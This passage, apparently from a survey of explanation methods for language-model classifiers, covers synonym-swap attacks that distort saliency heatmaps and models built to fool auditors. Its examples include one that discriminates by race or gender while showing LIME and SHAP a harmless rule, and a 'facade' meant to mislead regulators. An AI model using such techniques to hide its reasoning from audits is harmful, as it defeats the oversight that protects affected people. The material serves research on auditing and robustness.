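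### From pixels to words

With text, an attacker has to swap whole words. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, built an attack from such swaps. Their program works in five steps:

1. It ranks the words of a text by leave-one-out.
2. Starting with the most important word, it looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms.
3. It rejects swaps that change the part of speech or move the sentence too far from its original meaning, as measured by a separate sentence-embedding model.
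4. It keeps only the versions for which the classifier predicts the same label as before.
5. Among these, it picks the version whose heatmap differs most from the original, then moves on to the next word.

The table gives the average rank correlation between the original and new scores from integrated gradients, for sentences from film reviews. A value of 1 would mean the ranking hadn't changed. The "random" columns show the results when the program picks any acceptable version instead of the most damaging one. The third model is a BERT that Sinha and colleagues had trained to withstand attacks on its predictions.

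| Words changed | DistilBERT | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, random | Hardened BERT | Hardened BERT, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The attack works, but changing words at random also does much of the damage. With fewer than 10% of the words changed, the correlation for DistilBERT falls by 0.35 under attack and by 0.20 with random choices. More than half of the drop under attack therefore comes from rewording the sentence at all. The hardened BERT had the least stable heatmaps of the three models, so training a model to keep its predictions steady doesn't necessarily steady its explanations.

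The new sentences are also less natural than the originals. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick", and the model's confidence that the review is negative falls from 0.98 to 0.57. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was roughly twice as high for the altered sentences from film reviews as for the originals.

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, ran a broader test on five datasets, six architectures and three explanation methods: gradients, integrated gradients and attention. Their attack needs only the model's outputs and heatmaps. It masks each word in turn to find those that affect the heatmap most, then tries 15 near-synonyms for each. The attack lowered the correlation between old and new heatmaps on every dataset and model, and by much more than random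 swaps did. For gradients and integrated gradients, no architecture was clearly more robust than the others.

Attention weights in transformers were more stable than the other explanations, though less so in BERT's later layers. This stability does not necessarily make them better explanations, because a head that attends to the separator whatever the text is about will have very stable weights, and we can learn nothing about the prediction from them.

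An attacker may not even need access to the model. Ivankay and colleagues found that texts altered to mislead one model or method also changed the heatmaps of others, though less. They then compiled fixed lists of the most common replacements, such as "decent" for "good" and "cinematographic" for "movie". Applying these lists to new texts, without running any model, still changed the heatmaps more than random swaps did.

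Some of their replacements change the meaning. In a news story about an air base in Romania, their program replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", and the correlation between the heatmaps before and after the change fell to −0.07. The classifier still chose "world news" with 97% confidence, but the story now names a different politician, so a faithful heatmap could well change too. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a later attack that uses language models to choose replacements that fit the context. It changed explanations more than earlier attacks did and produced more fluent sentences, so poor synonyms can't be the whole reason heatmaps change.

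### Does rewording change what the model uses?

Ju and colleagues argue that none of these attacks proves that the explanation method failed, because the model's reasoning may have changed along with the wording. An unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, since a model guessing between two classes would keep its label half the time.

Ju and colleagues tested this with a classifier whose choice of words can be observed. One part selects about 20% of the words in a sentence, and a second part classifies the sentence from those words alone. They then searched for synonym swaps that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. With up to 10% of the words swapped, 31.8% of the film-review sentences had a version in which the model selected none of the same words, even when a synonym counted as the same word. With up to 20% swapped, the figure was 50.5%.

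This proves that a small rewording can change what a model relies on without changing the label it predicts. It doesn't show how often that happened in the attacks on DistilBERT or RoBERTa. The sentences average only about 19 words, so the model selects only around four, and a sentence with several opinion words has more than one good selection.

The confidence figures that Sinha and colleagues report are mixed evidence on whether the models' reasons changed. DistilBERT's average confidence on film reviews fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after four swaps, so the model was clearly responding differently. RoBERTa's confidence stayed at 0.98, but its heatmaps changed too. Steady confidence makes a change in the model's reasons less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the model could be equally confident for a different reason.

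Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to determine whether unstable explanations come from the model or from the explanation method. They added noise either to the word embeddings, which affects the model, or to the model's output probabilities, which affects only the explanation method. Noise in the embeddings changed the explanations, while noise in the output probabilities did not change the rankings. They concluded that the model is probably the main source of the instability.

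Their second result may follow automatically from how the tested methods work. They tested LIME and two methods based on Shapley values, all of which compare the model's outputs on many altered copies of a text. If every copy gets the same noise, each probability is shifted and rescaled in the same way, so comparing the copies gives the same ranking as before. They also didn't test gradients, which can change a lot because of sharp curvature even when the outputs barely change.

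The attacks on text therefore show only that a heatmap for one wording is not a reliable guide to how the model handles a paraphrase, and that someone who controls the wording can exploit this. This matters to an analyst who generalises from a few examples. The attacks don't show that either heatmap is wrong about its own text, whereas the facade model makes the heatmap misleading for the text being inspected. Wang and colleagues add that changing the input is unrealistic in many audits, because a regulator examining a particular decision already has the input.

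### Attacks on images, LIME and SHAP

Image classifiers and explanations that don't use gradients can be manipulated too. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned image classifiers so that their heatmaps always highlighted the edge of the picture, or so that the heatmaps for an elephant and a fire engine were swapped. The classifiers lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy, and a model trained to mislead one explanation method often misled others as well. LIME and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, don't need gradients, but they run the model on altered copies of an input that often look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a detector to recognise these copies. Their model decided purely by race or gender on real cases but used a harmless rule on altered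 copies, so the explanations described the harmless rule. They used tables of data about defendants, communities and borrowers. *SHLIME* (2025), which studies how to resist the attack, revisits their results on defendants. Ju and colleagues point out that a developer could use the same trick against leave-one-out by training the detector on texts with a word missing.

### Larger language models

The merged models that Wang and colleagues tested were no larger than BERT's large version, which has roughly 340 million parameters, and none of them generated text. The mathematical argument applies to models of any size that have gradients, but whether a small facade could outweigh the gradients of a large language model would have to be tested. The facade would have to dominate the gradient without changing which token the model chooses from tens of thousands of candidates. The weak results in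 question answering, where the model picks out a passage instead of choosing between two or three labels, suggest that this could be difficult.

Researchers now recognize manipulation as a weakness of explanation methods. Sarpong and Commey list it among the common failures of methods that score each input, along with sensitivity to the choice of baseline. They trace these failures to assumptions that users rarely see, and propose that studies report those assumptions with the heatmap.

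Some newer methods for language models avoid gradients altogether. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, cite the instability of word scores under paraphrase as a problem with earlier methods. They score each token of a prompt by how much knowing it raises the probability of the response:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(\text{response} \mid \text{whole prompt})}{\Pr(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with token } \mu \text{ unknown})}$$

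Shilpika and colleagues compute the lower probability by averaging over the tokens that could stand at position $\mu$, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it there. A facade that leaves the outputs nearly unchanged would have little effect on this score. The weighting may also make the trick of Slack and colleagues harder, because it gives little weight to improbable replacements, which a detector would recognise most easily. But Shilpika and colleagues evaluated the method on only seven prompts, with eight models, and did not test it against a developer trying to manipulate its results.

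## How the faithfulness of an explanation is tested

Researchers test the faithfulness of a heatmap indirectly because they can't look up what actually determined a language model's output and compare the heatmap with it. Every test assumes something about what would follow if the heatmap were faithful. Attention weights from the same kind of classifier can fail one test and do well in another, and much of the dispute over attention is therefore about which test to trust.

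### Agreement with another method

In their first test, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. A low correlation is evidence that attention is unfaithful only if the method it is compared with is faithful, and a high correlation could mean that both methods are wrong in the same way.

In *Order in the Court*, Neely and colleagues tested how closely established explanation methods agree. They trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT on five datasets, took 500 texts from each dataset, and compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which traces differences from a baseline input back through the network) and two approximations of Shapley values. The average Kendall's tau between these methods was 0.43 in the BiLSTM and only 0.11 in DistilBERT. On SST, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 in the BiLSTM but 0.05 in DistilBERT.

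Attention's average agreement with the other methods was about the same in both models, at 0.18 and 0.17. This is far below the other methods' agreement with one another in the BiLSTM, but above it in DistilBERT, where the researchers used attention rollout. Attention therefore looks like an outlier only in the BiLSTM, and only because the other methods agree with one another much more there than in DistilBERT.

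Neely and colleagues advise against judging an explanation method by its agreement with other methods unless the correct ranking of words by importance is known. They also doubt that a single correct ranking always exists. For example, if two words together show that one sentence contradicts another, neither word has to be the more important one.

### Deleting the highest-scoring words

Deletion tests check an explanation against the model's own behaviour. If a heatmap is faithful, removing the highest-scoring words should change the output a lot (*comprehensiveness*), and keeping only those words should leave it nearly unchanged (*sufficiency*). Serrano and Smith applied the same idea to a classifier's internal states.

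Tests that remove words assume that the model processes the shortened text much as it processed the full one. But a review without its twenty highest-scoring words may be unlike anything in the training data. If the prediction changes, the cause could be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar text. The tests also assume that each word contributes independently, which fails for a phrase like "not bad".

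Large language models add another difficulty because they can ignore the text and answer from knowledge stored during training, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites work in which models still predicted a sentiment after researchers had removed every word that expressed one.

Suppose a prompt contains a passage about the Eiffel Tower and asks which city the tower is in. If the model copies "Paris" from the passage, a heatmap that highlights "Paris" is faithful. But when a researcher deletes the word, the model can still answer "Paris" from memory, so the heatmap fails the test. The heatmap also fails if the model never used the passage, and in that case the test is right to reject it. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this second interpretation. The deletion test gives the same result in both cases, but a researcher can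 avoid the problem by using invented facts that the model can't have stored.

They add that deleting part of the input can make a model refuse to answer, and that even a missing comma can change its output. They discuss explanations that models write about themselves, but these objections apply equally to heatmaps.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes fine-tuning a model on texts with masked tokens, so that such texts are familiar to it during the test. The test masks the highest-scoring tokens, for example the top 10%, computes new scores for the remaining tokens, and repeats this until every token is masked. A separate check confirms that each masked text still resembles the training texts. The scores count as faithful only if the model's performance falls further than it does when tokens are masked at random.

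The company Guide Labs built a similar idea into an 8-billion-parameter language model, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The model learns to fill in masked tokens throughout its training, so it has a trained representation of "no information at this position". Neither approach helps explain a finished model that was trained without masked tokens.

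### When higher scores keep more words

Zhao and Shan proposed a softer deletion test for language models in 2024. It keeps each word's embedding with a probability equal to the word's score, and otherwise sets the embedding to zero. Their sufficiency measure is

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{kept}})}{\Delta_0}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{kept}}$ is the distance between the model's output distributions for the full text and the partly erased one, and $\Delta_0$ is the distance when the test erases every word. A value of 1 means that the kept words preserve the output completely.

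Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this measure. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more words, and a text with more words left tends to produce an output closer to the original. These are their results for IMDB reviews and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS |
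|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores kept the most words and beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, which kept the second most.

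Their remedy is to raise every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text, so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method scores the words in "awful dull film" as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives their squares, 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both methods rank the words the same way, but the first keeps 1.8 words on average and the second keeps 1.26. If $\pi$ is 0.6, $\alpha$ is 1 for the first method and 0.5 for the second, which makes the two sets of scores identical.

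After this correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS in both of the main models that Huang and Chan tested. The matching comprehensiveness measure still doesn't separate informative scores from noise on texts as short as the SST sentences, where random scores ranked first of nine methods in one model and second in the other.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness in both models. But in one of them, the lead comes from one dataset, BoolQ, where the values are several times larger than on the others. On the other four datasets, value zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT all average higher than Grad-ELLM. No method was clearly best on the corrected Soft-NS, and the methods generally beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words.

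### Retraining after deletion

If texts with words deleted differ too much from the model's training data, a researcher can also train a new model on them. Hooker and colleagues introduced this test for images in 2019 and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Researchers delete the highest-scoring part of every input in the dataset, retrain the model, and compare its accuracy with that of a model retrained after random deletions. If the scores are faithful, the first model's accuracy should fall further.

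When a text contains redundant clues, masking the important words and retraining the model can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. If a review calls a film great and adds that the writer liked it, a model retrained with "great" masked can do just as well by using "liked". *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) therefore recomputes the scores after each round of retraining. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should give "liked" a high score, and the next round will mask it too.

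They masked another 10% of the tokens in each round and summarised the results in one score. This score is 0 if the method does no better than random masking, and 100 if accuracy immediately drops to its level with every token masked. The table covers datasets that Jain and Wallace used, with the same BiLSTM design and with RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. "Gradient" in the table means the length of the gradient.

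| Dataset | Attention, BiLSTM | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient times input, BiLSTM | Integrated gradients, BiLSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
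| bAbI, task 1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Attention has the highest score in the BiLSTM on five of the eight datasets, even though these classifiers' attention correlated only weakly with gradients. Some of the leads are uncertain. On Diabetes, the 95% interval for attention (53.5 to 73.0) overlaps with the interval for the gradient. Attention clearly leads on SNLI and clearly does poorly on SST. Integrated gradients took 50 times as much computation here as the plain gradient. On SNLI, it was worse than random masking in the BiLSTM but was the best method in RoBERTa.

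The largest drops in accuracy usually came after masking the first 10 or 20% of the tokens. This supports the suspicion that the methods identify the most important words much better than they rank the rest. Differences in how the methods rank those remaining words account for most of the disagreement measured by Kendall's tau.

Retraining also has a side effect that Madsen and colleagues call class leakage. The importance scores are computed for the correct label, so a faithful method masks "bad" in negative reviews and leaves it in positive ones. In the new training data, "bad" becomes a sign of a positive review, so accuracy can rise when it should fall. They argue that this can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

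More fundamentally, the test examines retrained models instead of the model that someone wants explained. It measures how faithful a method tends to be for an architecture and a task. It would miss a facade that a developer added to one finished model, because models trained from scratch would not contain it. The test is also impractical for large language models, because it requires many rounds of training.

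### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also decide in advance which words will matter. Bastings and colleagues did this by planting nonsense tokens in training texts to create three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determined the label. In the second, that token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the label depended on which of two tokens came first. Adding the texts with shortcuts made each dataset 20% larger.

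They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test sets where every text contained a shortcut, these models averaged 99.9% accuracy, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. This means the other words in those texts didn't help predict the label, so the more accurate models must have used the planted tokens.

This check is less conclusive for pairs. Every text in those test sets contained both tokens, so a model could label them all correctly using just one. Bastings and colleagues had also added single tokens to some ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so that the model wouldn't treat the texts with shortcuts as a different kind of input. This may have discouraged the model from relying on one token, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether it did. In the LSTM's tests with pairs, gradient length found only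 about half of the planted tokens. It may have missed tokens that the model used, or the model may have ignored those tokens.

The results for BERT depend heavily on settings that are rarely reported with heatmaps. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of planted tokens that each version ranked at the top across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Version | Lowest | Highest |
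|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 87 | 100 |
| Average of the gradient's entries | 34 | 46 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token as baseline | 47 | 99 |
| Integrated gradients, padding token as baseline | 14 | 79 |
| LIME with 100 altered copies | 44 | 91 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 59 | 100 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. Averaging lets positive and negative entries cancel, so most of the planted tokens drop out of the top ranks. Another research group had used averaged gradients to look for single-token shortcuts and found only 12 to 13% of them. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the averaging.

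The planted-shortcut test has the most reliable ground truth of the tests described so far, at least for single tokens, but it covers a narrow case. Madsen and colleagues consider it the most valid of the earlier tests but warn that a model may behave very differently on texts without a planted shortcut. A method that finds a nonsense token that fully determines the label may still do badly on an ordinary review, where the evidence is spread over many words.

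### A needle in a haystack

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented a similar, training-free test for large language models. They hid one sentence, which gives the password to an invented place called Hagazin, in a long, unrelated text and ended the prompt by asking for the password. After confirming that the model answered correctly, they scored every token of the prompt for its importance to the answer.

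They count three parts of the prompt as relevant: the opening instructions, the hidden sentence and the final question. The *hit ratio* is the share of the total score that falls on these parts:

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score on instructions, hidden sentence and question}}{\text{score on all tokens}}$$

They tested seven existing methods on LLaMA-2-7B with prompts of up to 4,000 tokens. Even in the shortest prompts, every method assigned more than half of its score to the unrelated text. For prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, they used Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the share assigned to unrelated text rose above 90%. The table gives hit ratios in percent for six of the methods and for ABO, Zhang and colleagues' new method.

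| Method | LLaMA-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | LLaMA-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient length | 11.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
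| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 15.4 |

Much of the collapse in long prompts is arithmetic. The relevant parts stay the same size while the unrelated text grows, so a little noise on each of nearly 10,000 unrelated tokens adds up to most of the score. The first row gives the share $r$ of tokens that are relevant. With a hit ratio of $h$, the average relevant token scores

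$$\frac{h}{1-h} \cdot \frac{1-r}{r}$$

times as much as the average unrelated one. For AT2 on Mistral, this ratio is about 3.3 at 1,000 tokens and 8.2 at 10,000. The relevant tokens stand out *more* in the long prompt, even though the hit ratio has fallen by almost three quarters. Gradient times input on LLaMA-2-7B did get worse by this measure, from about 1.7 to 0.9.

In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, gradient length was a useful guide to which tokens to keep, despite having one of the worst hit ratios. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often the model still answered correctly. With half of the tokens gone, a 14-billion-parameter model was right 79.6% of the time when tokens were scored by gradient length, 81.7% with ABO, and 45.5% when every token had the same score. With 90% gone, the figures were 41.0%, 65.1% and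 3.6%.

Only part of the ground truth is certain. The model can't have known the password to an invented place, so the hidden sentence must affect its answer. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the unrelated text has no influence, and they report no measurement of it. Those tokens receive some of the attention, so removing them would leave more for the hidden sentence and could change the output, just as removing "film" changed the score of the toy review. A sensitivity score for the unrelated text could also be above zero because changing some of its tokens could introduce a different password.

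Counting all the opening instructions as relevant also means that a method can get a perfect hit ratio without identifying the password. For example, a method would do so if it gave its whole score to the first token of the prompt, which is a common attention sink.

ABO learns how much extra attention to each token would make the answer more likely, and uses those amounts as scores. It had the highest hit ratio in every setting, but still assigned more than half of the score to the wrong tokens. Zhang and colleagues designed both ABO and the test, so its lead still needs to be confirmed on a test that someone else designed.

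### An impossibility theorem

Some questions about a model are beyond certain methods however well they do in tests. An analyst may want to know, for example, whether a small increase in one input raises or lowers the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods can't guarantee a better answer than random guessing. The theorem has four conditions:

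- The method is complete (its scores add up to the change from the average output at the baseline) and *linear*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- The model may be any function in a class that includes simple functions made of straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.
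- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of small changes that the analyst is asking about.
- The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including the least favourable one.

Suppose the analyst uses some rule to decide from the score whether the output rises or falls. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right over all the models whose output rises, and sensitivity its lowest chance over all those whose output falls. Under the four conditions,

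$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

A model with one input shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Let $f(x) = x$, and let $g(x)$ equal $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $2 - x$ after that. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. Yet a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$, as their gradients of 1 and −1 at that point show.

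The theorem concerns the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores showed in which direction an input changed the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables but were also near chance on images. None of the experiments used text. The proof is for continuous inputs, though they note that it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

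The result covers only complete and linear methods and questions about changes near the input. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a result closer to their summary, with a proof checked in the Lean proof language. When inputs are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally accurate models can then rely on different inputs, so a ranking faithful to each model has to change from one model to another.

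Under Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, integrated gradients still satisfies completeness, so it correctly divides up a known total, even if the shares don't predict the effect of a small change. Gradients still correctly predict the effect of small enough changes, although in a model with a facade those changes may have to be very small.

An analyst can also skip the scores and run the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in an input, and the analyst wants to know whether it moves by at least $\varepsilon$ when the input moves by up to $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a test with $n$ random queries never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of

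$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries detect the effect of one input 92% of the time. For ten inputs that vary together, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A narrow question about text can take far fewer. For example, an analyst needs to run the model only twice to learn whether changing "she" to "he" alters one prediction.

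## Whether attention weights predict what large language models do

Attention weights can help find the passage behind a large language model's answer, but there is much less evidence that they show which words in that passage mattered. Some researchers change the attention weights and check whether the output changes, as Jain and Wallace did with classifiers in 2019. Others leave the weights as they are and test whether they predict how the output changes when part of the text is removed. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, because attention can control an output even when the weights are too noisy to interpret.

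### Shifting attention between contradictory messages

Zhang and colleagues, who tested saliency methods by hiding a password in a long text, also tried hiding three contradictory passwords. The messages gave the password to Hagazin as "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", and the models consistently answered with the first one they had read. The researchers then added a bias $b$ to the raw attention scores of the tokens in the second message, before the softmax. If those tokens have an attention mass of $m$ in some head, the bias changes it to

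$$m' = \frac{m\,e^{b}}{1 - m + m\,e^{b}}$$

For example, a bias of 2 would raise a mass of 0.05 to 0.28. As the bias rose from 1 to 2, the probability of "Vin" went from about 14% to about 40%, the probability of "Yin" fell, and the model's answer switched.

They also collected 50 school mathematics problems that a model had got wrong by misreading or overlooking a word. In one problem, 20% of a dance class take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model took 25% of the whole class and answered that 55% take hip-hop. When they biased it towards the word "remaining", it gave the right answer, 60%. Similar biases corrected its answers to 45 of the 50 problems. But the researchers picked the problems and the words by hand and don't report results for biasing other words, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway.

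In both experiments the output followed the attention, which is what Jain and Wallace often failed to see in their classifiers. This doesn't mean that the unaltered weights would have told anyone which message the model was going to follow. In fact, Zhang and colleagues leave the original weights out of ABO, their own saliency method. ABO gives each token $i$ one bias $\alpha_i$, shared by all heads and layers, and looks for the biases that minimise

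$$-\log p_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term rewards biases that make the answer $y$ more likely, and the second keeps most of them low. The researchers argue that adding the original weights to these biases would make the scores less clear, because heads also attend to tokens for positional and structural reasons that may be unrelated to the answer.

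### Shifting attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a similar bias and saw almost no benefit. To test whether function words (here articles, prepositions and punctuation) help a model carry context across a sentence, they raised the raw scores of all function words by up to 2 in every head and layer of four models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters.

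According to the paper, the bias increased attention to function words by 16 to 24%. These are relative increases in a small average, such as from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, though in only two runs. The paper describes the outcome only as "degradation" and doesn't define it precisely. Dangal and Shakya conclude that the decline of average attention with distance is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive".

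The intervention may have been weaker than it sounds. By the formula above, a bias of 2 produces such a small rise only in a head that already gives function words about 80% of its attention, which seems unlikely in models where the first token usually receives a large share. The starting value of 0.0113 also matches the average for all tokens at the same distance in another of their experiments, so the reported rise may not be specific to function words. They measured the rise only five tokens back, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where they acknowledge that the bias may have had less effect.

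Even a perfectly executed experiment that directed more attention to a comma or a "the" would be weak evidence against attention weights. These tokens contain no answer, so there is little reason to expect that more attention to them would help a model find one. Zhang and colleagues instead directed attention to a message that contained a different answer.

Dangal and Shakya also tested whether a model whose attention falls off quickly with distance is worse at retrieving facts. They placed four facts about invented names in a text and counted how often the model ranked the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

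| Model | Fall in average attention between 5 and 80 tokens back | Right name ranked first, 10 tokens back | Right name ranked first, 80 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 36.0% | 84.0% |

The paper presents OPT's lead over LLaMA at 80 tokens as the opposite of what the fall in attention would predict. This appears to be a mistake, because OPT's attention fell the least and its retrieval was the best, while GPT-2 came last on both. Three models can't establish a link between attention and retrieval, especially as GPT-2 has only a tenth of the parameters of the other two. The better evidence for the paper's conclusion is that LLaMA and OPT retrieved a fact better when it was further away, although their average attention at that distance was lower. But moving the fact also spread the four facts out,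 which may have made them easier to tell apart.

In a third experiment, Dangal and Shakya inserted commas between neighbouring content words as a rough stand-in for clause boundaries. This disturbed GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random content words at random places. They infer that function words matter through the information that builds up at their positions, rather than through the attention they receive. This can be only partly right, because information at a comma's position reaches other positions only if a head attends to the comma. The *amount* of attention may still be a poor guide to how much that information matters.

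### Where a head looks and what it moves

Research on circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task together, splits the work of an attention head into two parts. The queries and keys set the attention weights, which determine where the head moves information from. The value and output matrices determine what it moves. If we ignore the later layers and the final normalization, position $j$ adds

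$$\alpha_{ij}\; f(x_j) \cdot u_c$$

to the score of a possible next token $c$. Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector at position $j$ after the output matrix, and $u_c$ is the vector that the model uses to score $c$.

The heatmap of an *induction head* is easy to read. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability that it will come next. If a text mentions Anna Berg and later repeats "Anna", the head attends to "Berg" and makes "Berg" more likely. But the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes heads that suppress the right answer. If a head gives "Berg" a weight of 0.6, it adds 3 to the score of "Berg" when $f(x_j) \cdot u_c$ is 5 and subtracts 3 when it is −5, but the heatmap is the same in both cases.

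This would explain why the two bias experiments came out so differently. A head that copies names adds more to the score of "Vin" when it attends more to "Vin". If it attends more to a comma instead, it adds more of whatever the comma's representation holds and has less attention left for the names.

To test whether a head matters, researchers ablate it, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing that output with its average over many texts, and measure the change in the model's performance. Using the average is less likely to put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Testing the 144 heads in BERT's base version one at a time takes 144 evaluations. If removing heads hurts performance on only one kind of question, that is good evidence of what the heads do. The review cites 2025 work by Basile and colleagues in which removing heads associated with countries made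 a model worse at geography questions but not at others.

Ablation can also mislead. Two heads may do the same job, so removing either one changes nothing. Some backup heads become active only when another head is missing, which makes the missing head look unnecessary. One head may also have several unrelated jobs. A head's average importance doesn't show which word it relied on in a given text. To find that out, a researcher has to block the head's access to a word or change the word itself.

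### Attention maps that look meaningful

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) wanted to use attention to see how language models represent abstraction, for instance whether any attention head links "Labradoodle" to "dog". As is usual, they drew the attention maps of all heads and looked for strong links between related words.

They then shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the raw attention scores or swapped positions. The maps still looked linguistically structured, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats a sensible-looking map as evidence. Some of the structure may come from attention patterns that don't depend on meaning. For example, a head that always attends to the previous word will link many adjectives to their nouns in any English text.

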